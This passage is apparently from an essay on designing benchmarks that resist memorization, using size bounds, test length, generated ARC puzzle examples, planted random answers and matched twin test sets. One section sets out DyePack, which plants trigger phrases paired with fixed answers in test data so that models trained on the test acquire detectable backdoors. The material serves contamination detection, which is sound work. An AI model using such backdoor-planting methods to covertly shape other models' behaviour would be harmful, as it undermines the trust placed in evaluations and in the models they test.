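The writer Gwern Branwen accepts that charging for size prevents memorization but thinks the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) argues that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years because its rules exclude the large models that drive progress. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 TB of text to make up for its size, but the Hutter Prize provides only one gigabyte.

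Networks much smaller than a terabyte are also excluded. An entry must be smaller than 110.8 MB in total, so a network with more than about 55 million 16-bit weights would lose even if it predicted every byte perfectly. An entrant can leave the weights out of the entry by training the network during decompression, a method suggested in the contest's FAQ. Fabrice Bellard did this with a 56-million-parameter transformer and beat a leading conventional compressor on enwik9. But he used a graphics processor, which the Hutter Prize forbids, and according to the FAQ, large transformers are still too slow for the contest's time limit.

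Gwern doubts that a milder charge for size would work and proposes replacing it with a test on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would train their systems on a public snapshot of Wikipedia and submit them. The organizers would run the systems, perhaps monthly, on a fixed computing budget and score how well they predict the changes made to each article since. Entrants couldn't store these changes in advance, so the size of a submission would no longer matter. The task would also require some knowledge of the world, for example to predict which facts will go out of date.

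The second part of the proposal, meant to reduce wasted effort, would give every system the current champion's prediction before it makes its own. An entrant could match the champion by copying its prediction, and would earn credit only for the bits saved beyond that. A larger model that made the same predictions as the champion would gain nothing.

The Hutter Prize's organizers argue against any hidden test on the grounds that nobody can be sure it hasn't leaked. Future text largely avoids this problem, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an entrant could store a few thousand sentences in a submission and add them to articles after the deadline. Gwern suggests filtering out vandalism and edit wars, but that filter wouldn't necessarily remove accurate, well-written sentences.

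## Designing a test so that size is informative

If an evaluator can't lower the size limit on submissions, they can make the test longer. A 16 MB cap, as in Parameter Golf, doesn't stop a submission from storing the answers to a test like MMLU, whose answer key fits into 3.5 kB. The same cap would rule out storing all the answers to a long enough test.

### How long the test has to be

A submission of L bits is too small to reach a given score from stored answers if n·D is greater than L, where D is the number of bits per question that the score requires. The test therefore needs

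n > L / D

questions. A 16 MB file has 128 million bits, and a score of 90 percent on four-option questions takes 1.373 bits per question, so the test needs about 93 million questions, or 6,600 times as many as MMLU. A safety margin costs almost nothing. With sixteen more questions, the chance that any file of that size scores 90 percent on a random key falls below one in a million.

Longer answers reduce the number of questions a test needs. A ten-digit sum holds 33.9 bits, and a 100-digit number or a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours holds up to 332 bits. The table gives the number of questions needed at a score of 90 percent.

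| Submission | Four-option questions | Ten-digit sums | 100-digit numbers or 10 × 10 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA update, 26 bytes | 152 | 7 | 1 |
| Script, 10 kB | 58,000 | 2,700 | 270 |
| Parameter Golf file, 16 MB | 93 million | 4.3 million | 430,000 |
| Language model, 15 GB | 87 billion | 4 billion | 400 million |

A single machine that takes one second per question would need almost three years to answer 93 million questions. A tiny network that answers a thousand questions per second would need 26 hours. The approach is practical if the submission is a few kilobytes long, or a small update to a fixed base model, and if a program can write and check items with long answers. People can't write enough questions by hand, since even a 10 kB script needs four times as many four-option questions as MMLU has. No realistic test is long enough for a complete language model.

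An evaluator who has a program that generates test items could also keep some of the items secret. The size bound is most useful when the test has to be public, for example so that entrants can check their programs before submitting them.

### Hundreds of examples for each rule

The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship used a public test of this kind. *Code golf* is the hobby of writing the shortest program that does a given job. According to NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship*, the organizers wanted concise reference programs for the ARC-AGI puzzles, the benchmark that CompressARC was built for. Entrants wrote a Python program for each of the 400 training puzzles, and shorter programs scored higher. Incorrect programs earned minimal points, and the prize pool was $100,000, according to THEJOAI's event listing *NeurIPS 2025*.

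The original benchmark has only three to five examples for most puzzles. Moffitt (2025) explains in *ARC-GEN* that the organizers, based on experience with similar contests, expected many programs to store the output grids as large integers, sparse lists or compressed strings. He therefore wrote a generator for every puzzle. The generated tests contained 100,000 examples, an average of 250 per puzzle, and each program had to be right on those for its puzzle. Storing the outputs was still possible, but he expected such programs to be far too long to compete.

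We can check this for the first puzzle. The input is a 3 × 3 grid with some cells in one colour, and the output is a 9 × 9 grid with a copy of the input in place of each coloured cell. Mao (2025), in *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop*, gives the best public program as 58 bytes, or 464 bits. The generator colours between two and eight cells. If it chooses among nine colours, each output holds 11.7 bits on average, although a 9 × 9 grid in ten colours could hold 269. Storing outputs therefore takes more space than the rule once there are about 40 examples:

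464 / 11.7 ≈ 40

The outputs of five examples hold about 59 bits, or 7 bytes, so storing them in the program would leave 50 bytes for code to unpack them. The outputs of 250 examples hold about 2,900 bits, more than six times the length of the program.

Generating more examples helps only up to a point. This puzzle has only 4,509 possible inputs, and a table of all their outputs takes less than 7 kB, so no test built from it, however long, could rule out a table in a larger file. Short answers are also a problem. If a puzzle's output were a single cell in one of ten colours, 250 answers would hold at most 104 bytes of information, the same length as the program that Mao's team submitted for the second puzzle.

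That team finished 19th. Its language model agent produced working programs for about 360 puzzles, and the team wrote or adapted the rest. In the second puzzle, the solver must fill in enclosed areas. A conventional program that spreads inwards from the border took 320 bytes. The 104-byte version first fills every empty cell, then removes the filling wherever the cell to its left is open, rotating the grid after each pass. The team saved 216 bytes by finding a shorter rule, as the organizers had hoped teams would.

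### Does the program grow with the test?

Instead of comparing one program with one test, an evaluator can look at how the program's size changes as the task grows. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses growth to distinguish memorizing from knowing. A system memorizes if its description length grows with the number of outputs it can produce. It knows a domain if its description length stays fixed while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. Outputs are independent if having one of them doesn't help to describe another. Choi expresses this with a ratio called *intelligence density*:

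I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs and C is the description length. As the domain grows, the ratio falls towards zero for a lookup table and rises without limit for a system that knows.

Multiplication shows how a general method and a lookup table differ in size. A table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits, and another 100 bits for the rules of carrying and splitting numbers into digits give a method that works for numbers of any length. A table of products for all pairs of n-digit numbers grows at least a hundredfold with each additional digit.

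An electronic adding circuit falls between the two. The number of components it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, so its ratio stays constant. Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition, even if it gives the same answers as an adding program on every input it accepts.

This definition is hard to apply to a finite test. A lookup table that covers the whole test is a file of fixed size, like every other submission, and only inputs outside the table's range would reveal its limit. The definition also excludes some programs that clearly do more than look up answers. The 36-parameter adder can add ten-digit numbers it has never seen, but it stores the whole sum in one 64-bit number, which is accurate to about 16 digits, so it can't handle numbers of unlimited length without more precision. The definition doesn't include correctness, because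 Choi treats that as a separate question.

Choi suggests testing on problems large enough that stored answers are no longer plausible. The size bound can show how large that is. A 10 kB script has just enough room for the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, which take about 9.2 kB. The sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers take about 1.3 MB. If the script only stored answers, it would get fewer than 3 percent of random three-digit sums right.

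Measuring how a submission's size grows with the length of the test could also reveal a correction table that is too small to detect from a single file. In the earlier example, raising a classifier's score from 90 to 95 percent on 10,000 items took 4,440 bits. On 100,000 similar items it would take 44,400 bits, while the classifier could stay the same size. If a contest penalizes size, the evaluator can compare the best entries for a short test and a long one, and the difference in size indicates how many bits they store per item. If the contest instead caps size, an entrant could hide the growth by filling the unused space with random data from the start.

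### Answers that nobody can predict

If the evaluator assigns random answers to some items in the key, a model that never had access to the key cannot beat chance on them. On four-option questions, it will match about a quarter of the random answers, even if it has a trillion parameters. A match rate clearly above that must come from information about the key. The evaluator keeps a private list of these items and leaves them out of the official score.

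The formula for D converts the excess into a minimum number of stored bits. With 1,000 planted answers, chance gives 250 matches, usually within 27 either way. A match rate of 50 percent requires at least 208 bits about the planted answers, and 90 percent requires 1,373. If a submission stored the answers to a random share s of the test and guessed the planted items in the rest, it would match

s + (1 − s) / 4

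of the planted answers. A match rate of 47.5 percent would thus suggest that it stored about 30 percent of the key.

Planted answers are especially good at catching correction tables. Suppose a test with ten classes includes 100 planted answers. An honest classifier matches about ten of them and appears to get the other 90 wrong. If its builder corrects half of the apparent mistakes, the submission will match about 55 planted answers, whereas chance would rarely give more than 16. A careful builder could avoid most of the planted answers by correcting only the classifier's low-confidence answers, so the evaluator should also plant answers among the hardest items.

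*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea designed to survive ordinary training. It adds a short phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to a group of questions and lists the same randomly chosen option as the answer to all of them. A model trained on these questions tends to learn that the phrase goes with that option. The paper calls each pairing of a phrase and an option a *backdoor* and uses up to eight per test.

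To check a model, they find the option it chooses most often for each phrase and count how many of these match the planted ones. For a model that never saw the test, every match has a probability of 1/K, where K is the number of options. The number of matches among B phrases then follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of at least t matches is

Σ (B choose i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B

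This calculation holds even if the model favors some options over others. A model that always answers "A" when unsure still has only a 1/K chance of matching on each phrase, because the evaluator drew the planted options at random. With one phrase and ten options, however, a clean model has a one in ten chance of matching by luck, and two of the five clean models in the experiments did.

Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, for one pass over altered tests. Planted items made up a tenth of each test.

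| Test | Options | Matches by trained models | Matches by clean models | Chance of the lowest trained result for a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 7 or 8 of 8 | 0 or 1 of 8 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 8 of 8 | 0 or 1 of 8 | 1 in 5.8 million |

They also adapted the method to open-ended answers by planting opening phrases instead of options. With six backdoors, four of the trained models matched all six and the other matched four. A clean model would match at least four 0.127 percent of the time.

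Eight planted options, each chosen from ten, hold only 26.6 bits, so this design can't measure how much of the key a model has stored. But each phrase appears in many questions, which makes the pattern easier to learn than a separate random answer to each one. The method can miss a model trained on the test if training doesn't teach it the pattern or the developer removes it. Cheng and colleagues argue that having to remove backdoors would at least make cheating take more resources. They deliberately trained models on the altered tests, so their experiments don't show how often the method would catch accidental leaks in a live benchmark.

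Evaluators have to plant the answers before they release the test. Other methods of finding leaks after release are weak when a model has seen the test only once or twice. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that uses a model's internal activity and scored 54.0 for test items that appeared once in the training data and 51.9 for items that appeared twice, where 50 is chance. The paper also recommends publishing a *canary*, a unique string that makes copies of a test easier to find in training data, and notes that MMLU has none.

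Accidental errors in a published key can substitute for planted answers. An entrant who copied the key copied its mistakes too, while an honest solver would usually give the right answer. Li's set of obscure facts, for example, contained faulty questions. If three of its founding years were wrong in arbitrary ways, the chance of guessing all three from the range 1500 to 2025 would be about one in 146 million. But real errors are rarely arbitrary. The key and the model's answers may contain the same wrong year because it came from the same website, or because two people with the same name are easily confused. Matching errors are therefore weaker evidence of copying than matching random answers, unless the evaluator can trace how each error arose.

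### Short programs that fit only the test

A program can succeed by exploiting a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere, even on a test long enough to rule out stored answers. One Code Golf puzzle shows a cyan shape on a black grid, and the solution is the same shape in red, one row lower. Mao's article includes a Python program that solves it in 47 bytes.

The program moves the bottom row to the top, shifting the other rows down. It then replaces each colour's number, v, with its remainder after division by three (`v%3` in Python). Cyan is number 8, which leaves a remainder of 2, the number for red. This works because the shape is always cyan and the generator always leaves the bottom row empty. A green shape would disappear, because its number, 3, leaves a remainder of 0.

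Replacing `v%3` with `2*(v>0)` would turn shapes of any colour red but add four bytes. A size bound can't distinguish the two versions, because both are much too short to store the outputs. A contest that penalises size even gives the narrower version a better score.

New items expose a shortcut if they break the pattern it relies on. Mao's team found that some solutions in an existing collection for the ARC puzzles used shortcuts that worked on the original grids but failed on the generated ones. Several rules can fit a puzzle's few examples by accident, and hundreds of new examples eliminate most of these rules. Mao also attributes some failures to the generators, which occasionally departed from the original pattern.

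However, new items from the same source may share the pattern. Moffitt tested 108 programs from BARC, an earlier project on the ARC puzzles. All of them passed on examples from his own generators, which closely imitate the original puzzles, but only four passed on examples from RE-ARC, whose generators vary features such as colours, grid sizes and the number of objects. RE-ARC deliberately extends the original puzzles, so the other 104 programs may still be correct for those puzzles. But their failures show that a perfect score on many new items can depend on features that all the items share.

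Moffitt also guarded against the opposite problem, a generator that is narrower than the original puzzle. In one puzzle, the solver must outline rectangles and fill any holes in them. If its generator produced only solid rectangles, a program that ignored holes would pass. He therefore checked that each generator could reproduce every original example when given the right settings.

For tests written by people, *Excess Separability* recommends setting aside a random part of the questions at the start and releasing it separately. Creating this matched twin takes little effort at that stage. GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K, shows how useful a twin can be, but also how much work it takes to make one afterwards. A submission that has stored the public answers should score lower on the twin, but one that relies on the longest option usually being right will score about as well,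 because the same people wrote both parts. To expose that shortcut, the evaluator needs questions in which the length of an option gives no clue to the answer.
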